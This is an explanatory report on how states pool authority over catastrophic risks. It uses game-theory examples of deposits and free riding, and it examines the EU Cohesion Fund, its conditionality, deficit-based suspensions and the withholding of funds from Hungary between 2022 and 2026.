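# Pooling Authority over Catastrophic Risks: Lessons from the European Union and from Proposals for a World Agency Modelled on the IAEA

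## Why states pool authority over shared risks

A virus, a nuclear war or a thinning ozone layer harms people in countries that had no part in causing it, and no government can protect its citizens from such dangers through its own laws alone. States have sometimes responded by handing part of their authority to a common institution: a federation, a union such as the European Union (EU), or an international agency. Governments and researchers now debate whether to do the same for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

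The gravest of these dangers are called global catastrophic risks, a term the US Congress defined in law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) applies it to events that could significantly harm human civilization, or set it back, on a global scale. Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies.

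Researchers define global catastrophic risk in different ways. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, give a common definition, the risk that a significant fraction of humanity dies or that well-being falls sharply worldwide. They reserve "existential risk" for extinction and catastrophes of similar size. Baum (2009), reviewing Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports a numerical threshold of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. COVID-19 would meet that threshold on most estimates of its death toll, but Jehn and colleagues call it only one of the closest recent events to a global catastrophe.

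RAND, an American research institute, examined six of these threats in 2024 and concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising for a decade. It expected no change in the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, so the increase comes from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which human decisions affect.

Protection against such a risk is what economists call a public good, because everyone benefits from it, including those who paid nothing. A state that spends money on protection bears the whole cost but receives only a fraction of the benefit, so it spends less than it would if it counted the benefit to everybody, and hopes that others will spend more, which is known as free riding. When every state reasons this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. The economist Scott Barrett (1999)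 pointed out that an international system without a central authority may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same incentive in AI, where institutions that favour stronger safeguards fear falling behind faster rivals.

Rivals can cooperate on some safety work without any authority over them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that certain safety advances give a developer hardly any competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Pooled authority becomes worth considering where the safe choice requires a large sacrifice and mostly benefits others.

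How bad the problem is also depends on how separate efforts combine. Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses the example of a wall around a city. If the defence depends on the sum of all the builders' work, total effort counts. If the enemy will climb over at the lowest point, the weakest link decides. Greenhouse gases are close to the total-effort case, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Keeping bomb material away from terrorists is closer to the weakest link, because one badly guarded store can undo the care that every other country has taken. (For a few dangers, such as an asteroid, one successful effort by one capable state would protect everybody, and the case for shared authority is correspondingly thinner.)

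In Varian's total-effort model, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the rest free ride. In his weakest-link model, the least willing party sets the level of effort for everyone, because nobody gains by doing more. A larger group is more likely to include a party that can supply effort at low cost, which helps when total effort counts. But it is also more likely to include a very reluctant party, which is ruinous for a weakest-link risk, and a world body has more than 190 potential members.

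Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that weakest-link risks moderate the shortfall, because a party that reduces its effort lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. In Varian's model, the shortfall disappears if the members are identical. Problems arise when members are unequal or unsure how much effort the group needs. In laboratory games, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, found that this uncertainty did the most damage under the weakest-link rule, where nobody could make up for one low contributor.

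### Ten states and a fund

Suppose ten states face a total-effort risk. Complying with a safety rule costs a state 10 and gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 2. A state therefore loses 8 by complying, however many others comply, so no state complies and each ends with 0. If all ten complied, each would receive 20 in benefits and finish 10 ahead.

Now each state must contribute 9 to a fund, which pays 9 to each contributor that complies. Unclaimed money stays in the fund. The table shows what the tenth state ends up with when the other nine comply.

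| The tenth state's choice | Benefit received | Cost of complying | Net loss to the fund | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fund: complies | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No fund: does not comply | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Fund: contributes and complies | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fund: contributes, does not comply | 18 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Fund: refuses to contribute or comply | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

A state that has already paid in now gets 10 if it complies and 9 if it does not. Gerber and Wichardt (2007) proved in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* that, in general, the deposit must exceed the cost of complying minus the state's own benefit from complying. Here that is 10 − 2 = 8, so a deposit of 9 is enough. The scheme is attractive because the fund already holds the money. Refusing to repay a deposit is much easier than collecting a fine from a government afterwards,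 and each state can be required to prove that it complied.

The difficulty is in the last row, where a state that stays out altogether gets 18, more than it could get by joining. Gerber and Wichardt deal with this through an all-or-nothing rule. Unless every state pays its deposit, the fund returns all the money and the scheme lapses. A state that refuses then gets 0 instead of 18, so it does better to join and get 10.

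Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021), in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, do not find the threat credible. If one state refuses, the other nine would still gain 8 each by going ahead (18 in benefits less 10 in costs), so they would have little reason to abandon the scheme. As evidence, they cite the Paris Agreement on climate change, which almost all the remaining members promised to keep when the United States announced its withdrawal.

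Even with seven members earning 4 each, one could leave and collect 12 while the other six continued. Departures stop at six members, who earn 2 each. If one of the six left, the other five would only break even and would have no reason to continue. Economists call such a group internally stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies this test to infectious disease. With an agreement of six, the ten states gain 60 in total, of which the four outsiders receive 48. With an agreement of all ten, they would gain 100.

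Gersbach and colleagues propose a fund into which members pay a large sum at the start. The fund invests the money and each year pays members in proportion to the emissions they have cut. A country that leaves forfeits future payments from the fund. They estimate that an initial fund of less than 0.5% of world output could keep every region of the world as a member, but only with "modest" targets, under which members take account of just part of the harm they do to one another.

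Some experimental evidence supports the use of deposits. Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that deposits raised contributions without a strong regulator, even when they were too small in theory to deter cheating. However, the participants were individuals in a laboratory who did not have to answer to a parliament.

Conditional funding works only if states are bound to contribute. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* calls commitments that states are free to abandon "cheap talk", and under international law a treaty binds only the states that join it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, concluded that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. A federation enforces participation through taxes. The EU comes close to that with its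 Cohesion Fund, which supports poorer members from a budget that every member must finance.

The calculation changes for a weakest-link risk, where the benefit of 20 arrives only if all ten states comply. A state that trusts the other nine now gains 10 by complying and nothing by cheating, so it needs no fund. But complying is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others comply is better than even, so each of them, acting independently, must be about 93% likely to comply. With 190 states and the same stakes, the figure is above 99.6%. Inspection is valuable here because it reassures states that already want to comply. Money is still useful when a state finds compliance unusually expensive. If one state's cost were 25, a payment of 6 from the others would bring it in, and they could easily afford it.

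### From intergovernmental body to federation

Institutions that might run such a fund or such inspections range from intergovernmental bodies through supranational ones to federations. In an intergovernmental body, states cooperate but each is bound only by what it has accepted. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation is purely intergovernmental because it takes all decisions by consensus and its conventions bind only the members that ratify them. In a supranational body, decisions bind every member, including those that voted against them. In a federation, such as the United States, a constitution divides authority between a central government and member states. A world government would be a federation of all countries, and some writers argue that catastrophic risks require one.

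The EU is supranational in many fields and intergovernmental in others, such as foreign policy, where each member keeps a veto. The European Commission proposes laws and checks that members apply them. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, adopt the laws jointly, and the Court of Justice settles disputes over what they mean. The EU falls short of a federation chiefly because, under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), it may use only the powers its members have conferred on it.

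The phrase "pooling sovereignty" is often used for two different arrangements, pooling and delegation. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) defines pooling as joint decision-making among the states themselves, which goes furthest when they give up the veto and accept majority votes. A state that pools authority may lose a vote on something it cares about. Delegation is a conditional grant of authority to an independent body, such as a secretariat, which may then pursue its own agenda.

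Hooghe and Marks scored 72 organizations on both measures as they stood in 2010 and found practically no correlation between them (0.02). The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, pools a great deal of authority. Its members vote by simple majority, and since 1972 it has routinely presumed that a state accepts a new rule unless it objects in time. But its staff of about 300 do little beyond secretarial work. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take a member state to court, but the members kept their vetoes over final decisions.

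In their data, organizations with many members tended to have more pooling and delegation, presumably because any one of 190 members with a veto could block a decision. Organizations with a broad range of tasks delegated more but pooled less, since governments fear being outvoted on matters that could hurt them at home. An agency with worldwide membership and one narrow task therefore seems most likely to do without a veto. But these are only tendencies across organizations in a single year, and shipping rules do not affect a state's survival the way nuclear weapons do.

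### Rules, inspection, punishment and exit

An institution has binding powers when it can make rules, inspect or punish without asking the party concerned for consent each time. Control over exit belongs with these powers, because a member that can leave without losing anything can escape the other three. The ten-state fund needs all four. Somebody must define compliance and check which states have complied. The fund must be entitled to keep the 9, and something must stop a state from collecting its 18 outside the fund.

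Four questions therefore apply to any institution that pools authority. Who makes the rules, and do they bind a state that voted against them? Who may inspect, and can a state refuse an inspection? What happens to a state that breaks the rules? Can a member leave, and what are the consequences if it does?

An institution can have one strong power and another weak one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in many countries but has no force of its own to stop a violator. Punishment is generally the hardest power to obtain. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* models a body that uses rewards while few states cooperate and switches to penalties once cooperation has spread. The paper acknowledges that climate agreements are unlikely to manage this because penalties between states are so difficult to impose.

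The rules for leaving a shared arrangement get less attention than they should. In many countries a government can leave an environmental agreement more easily than it can join one, according to *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance*. The paper's example is Canada's withdrawal in 2013 from the UN convention against desertification. Leaving the EU is lawful but expensive, as it was for the United Kingdom, and an American state has no right to secede on its own.

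### Subsidiarity

Even when the case for common authority is strong, states must still decide how much of it to hand over. The EU is guided by subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to take them effectively. According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, the EU may act outside the fields reserved to it alone only if its members cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can do better because of the scale or effects of the action.

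National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft law breaches subsidiarity. If the objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes, the institution that drafted the law must review it, a procedure known as the yellow card. Parliaments have used it three times. The Commission withdrew one proposal, on the right to take collective action such as strikes, though it denied breaching the principle, and it kept the other two. As of 2021, the Court of Justice had never struck down a law for breaching subsidiarity. So far, the principle has mainly required the EU to give reasons for acting.

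Catastrophic risks easily pass the test of scale, but that does not settle which powers should move above the state level. Varian showed that for a weakest-link risk, it is not enough in general to make parties pay whenever the system fails. A court has to set a standard of due care and charge those who fall below it. Applied to states, this result supports a common minimum standard and a body to check compliance. It gives no reason for a central body to decide how each state meets the standard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise holds that coordination on AI does not require identical regulation everywhere, so long as states attend to the gaps that cross-border development and use create.

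## The EU Cohesion Fund: money in return for closer union

The Cohesion Fund uses money from the EU budget to help poorer member states pay for transport and environmental projects. Only members below an income threshold are eligible, and they must meet stated requirements to receive the money, an arrangement known as conditionality. The fund is part of the EU's cohesion policy, which aims to narrow the gap between rich and poor areas. Two larger funds, the European Regional Development Fund and the European Social Fund Plus, give money to regions in every member state.

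The ten-state example assumed that a common fund would refuse to pay a state that broke the rules. The Cohesion Fund has had this power for about thirty years, and its record shows how willing governments are to use it against one another.

### Maastricht, Lisbon and Edinburgh

European leaders agreed on the fund at their Maastricht summit in December 1991, where they also settled the treaty that created the European Union and set out the path to a single currency. A month later a British minister told Parliament that the fund would benefit Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland, whose gross national product per head was below 90% of the average (Hansard, 1992).

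At a summit in Lisbon in June 1992, the leaders agreed that the promised fund should start early in 1993. The Commission had proposed 10 billion ecu (the unit of account that preceded the euro) for 1993–1997, according to the record of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1992). In Edinburgh in December, the European Council (1992), the body in which the heads of government meet, set the total at 15.15 billion ecu for 1993–1999, in 1992 prices. The first five years of that schedule add up to exactly 10 billion, so the leaders in effect accepted the Commission's figure and added two years.

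The fund could not legally exist until all members had ratified the Maastricht Treaty. A British minister explained in Hansard's *Maastricht Treaty* (1993) that the Edinburgh summit had therefore asked for a temporary instrument based on the existing treaty. The permanent regulation followed in May 1994.

Many accounts treat the fund as compensation for the budget discipline that monetary union required. Dicharry, Nguyen-Van and Pham (2019), in a paper on how best to divide the fund among countries, partly accept this. To adopt the single currency, a country had to cut its deficit to about 3% of GDP. Governments often cut investment first, because it is easier to postpone a motorway than to reduce pensions. Because the EU paid most of the cost, a poor country could build the motorway and still cut its deficit.

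The founding texts support this reading. The Edinburgh conclusions opened the fund only to countries with a programme for meeting the treaty's conditions on government deficits. The recitals of *Council Regulation (EC) No 1164/94* (1994) refer to the "determined effort" those countries would need to qualify for the single currency.

But the fund continued after that effort had succeeded. In March 1999, when Spain, Portugal and Ireland were already using the euro, EU leaders gave it another €18 billion for 2000–2006 (European Commission, 2000). In the 2021–2027 budget, about 60% of the fund's money is for Poland, Czechia, Romania and Hungary, none of which has adopted the euro. EU deficit rules apply to every member, with or without the euro, but the amounts countries receive from the fund have never depended on how much they had to cut.

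The fund was also a modest part of what the four countries obtained. The Edinburgh agreement promised them about 85 billion ecu from all the EU's regional funds over seven years, and the Cohesion Fund was less than a fifth of that. The four countries' bargaining power is a simpler explanation and fits these facts better. The Maastricht Treaty needed the approval of all twelve members, so each of the four could have blocked it, and Spain's prime minister, Felipe González, pressed hard for money in return. Budget discipline was a good argument for the money, but the four could insist on getting it because they had a veto.

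### Who receives the money, and how much

A country qualifies for the fund if its gross national income per head, adjusted for differences in prices, is below 90% of the EU average. For 2021–2027 the EU used average incomes from 2015 to 2017, and fifteen countries qualified: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia.

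The European Commission's *Cohesion Fund (CF)* gives the budget for these seven years as €48.03 billion in current prices, which include an assumed inflation rate of 2% a year. In 2018 prices, which the leaders used in their negotiations, the budget is about €42.6 billion. Of the €48.03 billion, €11.29 billion goes to the Connecting Europe Facility, a separate EU programme for transport links, leaving about €36.6 billion for the countries' own programmes. The whole fund is worth roughly 0.3% of the recipients' combined GDP each year.

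Regulation 2021/1060 contains the common rules for the EU's regional funds, and one of its annexes gives the formula for dividing the Cohesion Fund. The formula starts with a notional total of €62.90 per inhabitant per year, then calculates each country's share from its population, land area and income. The table applies these steps to Portugal, using rounded figures for 2015–2017.

| Step | Result for Portugal |
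| --- | --- |
| Share of the 15 countries' population | 10.3 million of 125.4 million, or 8.2% |
| Share of their land area | 92,000 of 1.37 million km², or 6.7% |
| Average of the two shares | 7.5% |
| Adjustment for income | Income per head is about 13% above the group's average, so the share falls by a third of that, to just under 7.2% |
| Notional total for seven years | €62.90 × 125.4 million × 7 = €55.2 billion |
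| Portugal's amount, in 2018 prices | Just under €4 billion |

Portugal's actual allocation, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1131* (2021), is €4.45 billion in current prices, or about €3.95 billion in 2018 prices. The formula predicts this allocation almost exactly.

The calculation does not match the actual allocation for several other countries. The same steps would give Poland nearly €15 billion in 2018 prices, but it received less than €11 billion. The annex also limits each country's total receipts from the regional funds, both as a share of its GDP (from 1.5% to 2.3%, with the higher limit for the poorest) and relative to what it received in the previous budget. A limit based on GDP restricts large, poor countries most. Estonia's allocation is about €800 per inhabitant in current prices and Romania's is about €235, although Romania is poorer.

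Income therefore decides which countries qualify but has fairly little effect on how much they get. A country with twice the group's average income would lose only a third of its share. Unlike the payment to the high-cost state in the ten-state example, a country's share does not depend on what compliance costs it.

### From programme to payment

The EU and its member states run the fund together, under a system called shared management. Each government writes programmes that set out what it wants to achieve over the seven years, and the Commission negotiates and approves them. National or regional authorities then choose the projects, sign the contracts and check the invoices. National auditors examine a sample of the spending, and the Commission and the EU's own auditors can check it again.

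The EU pays up to 85% of the cost of a programme's priorities, and the country co-finances the rest. Apart from small advances, the EU only reimburses money that has already been spent. Suppose a country spends €100 million on a railway line with the full 85% support and claims €85 million. The Commission pays 95% of the claim, or €80.75 million, and keeps back €4.25 million until it has accepted the accounts for that year. If auditors later find that officials broke the procurement rules, the Commission can reduce the payment.

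Countries must also claim the money by a deadline, or it goes back to the EU budget. For most of the 2021–2027 period, the deadline is the end of the third year after the EU commits the money, a rule known as n+3. Countries had until the end of 2025, for instance, to claim money committed for 2022. For the last year's money, the limit is two years (n+2).

Like the fund in the ten-state example, the Commission already holds the money. A government that disagrees with a decision has already paid its contractors and is waiting for the EU's share. If the delay goes on, the government can eventually miss the deadlines and lose money it has not yet claimed.

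### Enabling conditions

Before the Commission reimburses spending, a country must meet the enabling conditions that apply. Four of these cover all spending and require working systems for public procurement, state aid, respecting the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and carrying out the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities. Sixteen others concern particular kinds of investment. For example, a country that wants money for waste treatment needs an up-to-date waste management plan, and one that wants money for railways needs a national transport plan.

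A government can start a project and bill the Commission before it meets the condition. But the Commission will not pay until it agrees that the condition is met, except for spending that helps to meet it. The country must also keep meeting the condition until the end of the budget period. In the 2014–2020 budget, the equivalent requirements applied mainly at the start, so a government could satisfy the Commission by passing a law and then neglect that law.

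Most of these conditions relate closely to the spending. It makes sense to ask for a transport plan before paying for a railway, and a government that wants the railway has its own reasons to write one. The condition on fundamental rights covers matters much further from the spending, such as the independence of courts. The Commission relied on it when it withheld money from Hungary in 2022.

### Suspensions for excessive deficits

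The fund has been linked to countries' deficits since it was created. EU governments, meeting in the Council, can declare that a country has an excessive deficit and set a deadline for correcting it. If the Council later decides that the country has not taken effective action, the EU can suspend part of the country's funding.

The Council first suspended Cohesion Fund money in 2012, in the case of Hungary, which had been under the deficit procedure since it joined the EU in 2004. In January the Council concluded that Hungary had improved its accounts mainly through one-off measures. In March it suspended about €495 million of the country's Cohesion Fund money for 2013. That was 29% of what Hungary was due to receive from the fund that year and about 0.5% of its GDP. The government adopted further savings, and in June the Council lifted the suspension. Hungary lost no money, because the suspension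 would have taken effect only in January 2013.

The threat may have worked, as Hungary took the measures within about three months of the Council's decision. But the government was also seeking a loan from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, which gave it other reasons to act. The choice of Hungary also drew criticism. The day before the Council voted, euro-area ministers had agreed to a looser deficit target for Spain. The EU could fine euro countries for their deficits, but Hungary did not use the euro, so withholding Cohesion Fund money was the only financial penalty available.

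Spain and Portugal were next. By then, the EU had extended the penalty from the Cohesion Fund to its other regional funds and made it harder to block. Once the Council found that a country had not taken effective action, the Commission had to propose a suspension, which would take effect unless a qualified majority of governments voted against it within a month. The reform was meant to prevent governments from sparing one another.

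In July 2016 the Council found that neither country had taken effective action. It then set their fines at zero, on the Commission's recommendation. The Commission still had to propose suspending funds, but first it had to discuss this with the European Parliament, where many members argued that poor regions should not suffer for decisions made by finance ministries. By November both governments had submitted budgets that the Commission considered good enough. It put the deficit procedures on hold and concluded that it no longer had grounds to propose a suspension, so neither country lost any money.

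The voting rule made little difference, because officials and ministers who wanted to avoid a penalty could extend a deadline or accept a new promise at an earlier stage. In the theory of deposits, a fund pays or refuses according to a fact that everybody can observe. But whether a government has taken "effective action" is a matter of judgment, and the people making that judgment needed the government's cooperation.

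### Does the money produce growth?

The value of the threat also depends on how much the money is worth to those who receive it. This is hard to measure by comparing regions that received a lot with regions that received little, because the EU gives more to regions that are doing badly. Several economists have avoided this problem with a method called regression discontinuity, which uses a threshold in the rules. A region with a GDP per head below 75% of the EU average qualifies for the highest level of support from the regional funds. A region at 74% is otherwise much like one at 76%, so if it grows faster afterwards, the money is the likely cause.

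Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich (2010), in *Going NUTS*, applied it to three budget periods between 1989 and 2006. They found that the highest level of support raised growth in GDP per head by about 1.6 percentage points a year but had no clear effect on employment. Pellegrini and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the effects of European Regional Policy on economic growth*, used the same threshold for 1995–2006 and found a smaller effect on growth, between 0.6 and 0.9 points a year. Over a seven-year budget, the first estimate implies a region about 12% richer than it would otherwise have been, and the second implies one between 4% and 6% richer.

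Later work by Becker and his co-authors was less encouraging. In a 2013 paper they found that the money led to faster growth only in the roughly 30% of regions with a sufficiently educated workforce and good enough institutions. In 2018, with data up to 2013, they found that the gains did not last long, and that regions which lost the highest level of support grew more slowly afterwards. This would be a natural result if the money mainly raised demand while it was being spent, since a railway that made a region more productive should go on doing so after the payments stopped.

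None of these studies measured the effect of the Cohesion Fund on its own. They used the 75% threshold for regions, whereas the Cohesion Fund has a 90% threshold for countries, and only a handful of countries are close enough to it to compare. The studies also don't show whether the right countries get the money. Dicharry and colleagues examined that question by comparing the actual division of the Cohesion Fund with a theoretical optimum.

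Scotti, Flori and Pammolli (2022), in *The economic impact of structural and Cohesion Funds across sectors*, came closer to what the Cohesion Fund does, because they separated different kinds of spending. Transport and energy had the largest positive effects. Environmental spending reduced growth at first and raised it only in the medium and long term. The Cohesion Fund pays for both transport and the environment, so a study that stopped at the end of a seven-year budget could easily underestimate it. (A sewage plant is also worth having for reasons that GDP does not capture.)

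The economic historian Nuno Palma makes a much more hostile case in *Europe's Poison Pill* (2026), arguing that cohesion funds should end because they entrench stagnation, distort incentives and allow governments to put off essential reforms. He compares their effect to the resource curse, in which some countries rich in oil or minerals grow slowly because people compete for the income from these resources instead of producing other things.

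Supporters of the fund point to countries that no longer qualify for it. According to an anniversary text from Press Club Brussels, the fund has invested nearly €179 billion over 30 years, and Ireland and Spain were the first to rise above the 90% threshold. But Greece and Portugal, the other two original recipients, still qualify after three decades, as Palma would expect. Both outcomes are weak evidence of the fund's effect, because Ireland also attracted a great deal of American investment, Greece went through a debt crisis, and nobody knows how any of the four would have done without the money.

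The threshold studies are a better answer to Palma, but only a partial one. They contradict the idea that the funds generally reduce growth while a region is receiving them. They are weaker evidence about his main claim, which concerns whole countries over decades, because a national government that postpones reforms would hold back regions on both sides of the 75% line equally. The finding that gains fade and depend on good institutions is compatible with his argument. His comparison with oil is weakened by the size of the funds, since Portugal receives a little over 1% of its GDP a year from all the regional funds together, far less than the major oil exporters earn from oil.

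Palma's claim about reforms matters most for pooling authority. If he is right, unconditional money makes a government less willing to reform, and conditions have to overcome resistance that the money helped create. The Commission now wants to tie much more of the money to reforms.

### The plan for 2028–2034

In July 2025 the Commission proposed merging money for cohesion, farming, fisheries, migration and security into one fund. The Cohesion Fund would keep its name, but each country would have a single national and regional partnership plan. These 27 plans, and one for cooperation between regions, would replace about 540 programmes.

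The new fund would have about €865 billion in current prices, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 09/2026* (2026), compared with about €785 billion for the equivalent programmes in 2021–2027. The increase comes from inflation. In 2025 prices, assuming 2% inflation a year, the new fund would have roughly €770 billion, compared with roughly €800 billion for the earlier programmes. The programmes' share of the EU budget would fall from about 63% to nearly 44%. Countries could also borrow up to €150 billion from the EU for their plans.

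The proposal would also change how the EU pays. At present it mostly reimburses costs, but it would instead pay when a country reached an agreed milestone or target, such as passing a law or completing a certain length of track. The Commission took this model from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's COVID-19 recovery programme. The Council, acting on a proposal from the Commission, would approve each plan, so governments would have a say in one another's reforms.

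The auditors doubt that paying for results would be more demanding than paying invoices. Payments would be based on costs estimated in advance, so if a country estimated €100 million for a project and spent €80 million, the EU would still pay on the basis of €100 million. Many of the targets would measure activity, such as the number of people on a training course, rather than whether anyone had learned anything. The Commission would pay on a government's declaration that it had met a target and would not have to check first, although the pandemic programme required it to. A government that broke procurement law in the process would face no financial consequences under the proposal as written.

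The auditors also criticised a new deadline, n+1, which would give countries one year to spend money after the EU commits it. The deadline should reduce the backlog of unspent funds, but it would favour projects that a country can finish quickly over complex ones that might do more good. That could disadvantage the railways and water systems that the Cohesion Fund has traditionally paid for. The present arrangement also has faults, including complicated rules and what the auditors call an overly high rate of error. They agree that a single fund could reduce fragmentation, but they expect the simplification to benefit mainly the Commission and national governments, and to do little for the regions and organisations that run the projects.

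Regional politicians object mainly to the shift of power towards national capitals. The Committee of the Regions, which represents them in Brussels, wants the plans to include a subsidiarity clause and an assessment of their effects on regions, according to APA-OTS's *Regionen und Rechnungshof fordern einen transparenteren und ortsbezogenen EU-Haushalt* (2026). The committee's president, Kata Tüttö, warned of "hidden centralisation". According to the European Parliament's *National and regional partnership plans, European territorial cooperation and EU facility 2028-2034* (2026), Parliament strongly opposed the idea of one plan per country in May 2025, two months before the Commission proposed it.

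The Commission's design may change. According to OBCT's *The future of cohesion policy held hostage by EU governments*, Parliament and the Council are ready to negotiate a version that simplifies the rules and keeps the programmes separate. The dispute over the amount of money is further from a solution.

On 21 November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the European Council, proposed an EU budget of about €1.78 trillion for the seven years, roughly 10% less than the Commission wanted. His plan would cut regional funding below its current level in constant 2025 prices. *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that a summit then failed to reach agreement in the early hours of 27 November. Seven countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, wanted a smaller budget, while 17 "Friends of Cohesion", including Italy, Poland,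 Romania and Spain, defended regional and farm spending. Germany also made its support depend on all 27 members helping to finance Ukraine, which Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia wanted to avoid.

Every government must agree to the seven-year budget and Parliament must consent to it, but the Council can adopt the detailed rules for the funds by qualified majority. A country can therefore be outvoted on the conditions but still has a veto over the total, much as the four poorer members had a veto in 1992. The leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December. President Emmanuel Macron has said that if they fail, France will not conclude the talks before its presidential election in the spring of 2027. His successor would then have to take them up in the second half of the year, only months before the new budget is due to start.

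## Withholding EU money from Hungary, 2022–2026

In December 2022 the EU suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding because of corruption and weak control of public money. The sum was about 3.7% of Hungary's GDP that year, compared with the 0.5% it had briefly stood to lose in 2012 over its deficit. The suspension lasted almost four years, and for much of that time the EU also withheld larger amounts under other rules.

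Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, had used a two-thirds majority in parliament to rewrite the constitution and put allies in charge of courts and regulators. Article 7 of the EU treaty allows governments to suspend a member's voting rights in response, but only after all the other governments agree that the member has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. Poland's government had its own dispute with the EU over judges, so Hungary and Poland could each protect the other with a veto, but neither could veto a decision to withhold money.

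### Three ways to withhold money

Regulation 2020/2092, usually called the conditionality regulation, has applied since January 2021. The Commission investigates a country and proposes measures, and the Council adopts them by qualified majority, meaning 55% of member states (15 of the 27) with 65% of the EU's population. The Commission had wanted its proposals to take effect unless a qualified majority voted against them, as with the later penalties for deficits. Governments refused, so a country avoids the measures if no qualified majority supports them.

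The Commission must show that a breach of the rule of law affects the EU budget, or seriously risks affecting it, "in a sufficiently direct way". Evidence that a government has weakened its courts or tolerated corruption is not enough by itself. Rigged tenders for EU-funded roads meet the test, and so can a failure to prosecute the people who rigged them. Pressure on newspapers does not, unless it is connected to EU money. (American courts also expect conditions on federal grants to relate to the purpose of the grant.) Any measures must be proportionate, and the government must still pay the builders, farmers and students who were counting on EU support.

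Hungary and Poland could not block the regulation, but in late 2020 they threatened to veto the financing of the EU's seven-year budget and its COVID-19 recovery fund. EU leaders ended the standoff by declaring that the Commission should not use the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on it. The two countries then challenged the regulation in that court, arguing that the EU's power to make financial rules did not cover judgments about a country's institutions, and that the regulation was a way around Article 7.

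The Court rejected both arguments on 16 February 2022. It held that the regulation protects the budget and does not punish breaches of EU values as such, and that Article 7 is not the only lawful means of defending the rule of law. The link to the budget was essential to this reasoning, because without it the regulation would have looked much like Article 7 with the veto removed.

The enabling condition on fundamental rights works differently, because the Commission alone decides whether a country meets it. In 2022 the Commission found that Hungary fell short in four areas, which the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026) lists as judicial independence, academic freedom, the right to asylum and a "child protection law" (which restricts material about homosexuality). The failings in the courts mattered most, because they blocked almost all of Hungary's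 €22 billion in cohesion money, according to Telex's *European Parliament to sue Commission over partial release of Hungary's frozen funds* (2024).

The third instrument was the recovery fund. In December 2022 the Council approved Hungary's plan for using it. The plan contained 27 milestones on corruption, courts and auditing that the government had to meet before it could receive any regular payment. Many of these repeated EU demands under the other two instruments, so a single reform could help release money from more than one source. Countries had to reach their milestones by 31 August 2026, and the EU could make no payments from the fund after that year.

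### From suspension to release

The Commission opened the procedure under the regulation in April 2022, about three weeks after Orbán won his fourth election in a row. In September it proposed suspending 65% of the money in three programmes for the environment, transport and local development, or €7.5 billion. Hungary promised 17 remedies, including a new Integrity Authority to monitor public contracts, but the Commission concluded that serious weaknesses remained. The Council gave Hungary some credit for its efforts and suspended 55% instead, or €6.3 billion. It also barred new EU grants to the trusts that ran about 20 Hungarian universities. Several of these trusts had government politicians on their boards.

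The table tracks the main sums, each as a share of Hungary's 2022 GDP (about €170 billion). The amounts overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Date | Event | Amount | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | The Council suspends part of three programmes | €6.3 billion | 3.7% |
| December 2022 | The Commission withholds cohesion payments over fundamental rights | Almost all of €22 billion | About 13% |
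| December 2023 | The Commission accepts Hungary's judicial reforms | €10.2 billion | 6% |
| End of 2024 and of 2025 | Suspended money lapses | About €1 billion each time | 0.6% each time |
| October 2026 | The Council lifts its measures | €4.2 billion | 2.5% |
| November 2026 | The Commission clears most of the recovery payment | Up to €10 billion | 5.9% |

In December 2023, the Commission allowed Hungary to claim reimbursements of up to €10.2 billion, after a law that May gave a council of judges more say over how the courts were run. dpa's *European Parliament will sue over EU payments to Hungary* put the money still unavailable to Hungary at about €21 billion, including the recovery fund.

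Hungary permanently lost only the money that lapsed. Under the regulation, the EU can carry a year's suspended money forward for only two years, so the portion for 2022 expired at the end of 2024 and the portion for 2023 a year later. Because of these two losses, the Council could restore only €4.2 billion of the €6.3 billion it had suspended.

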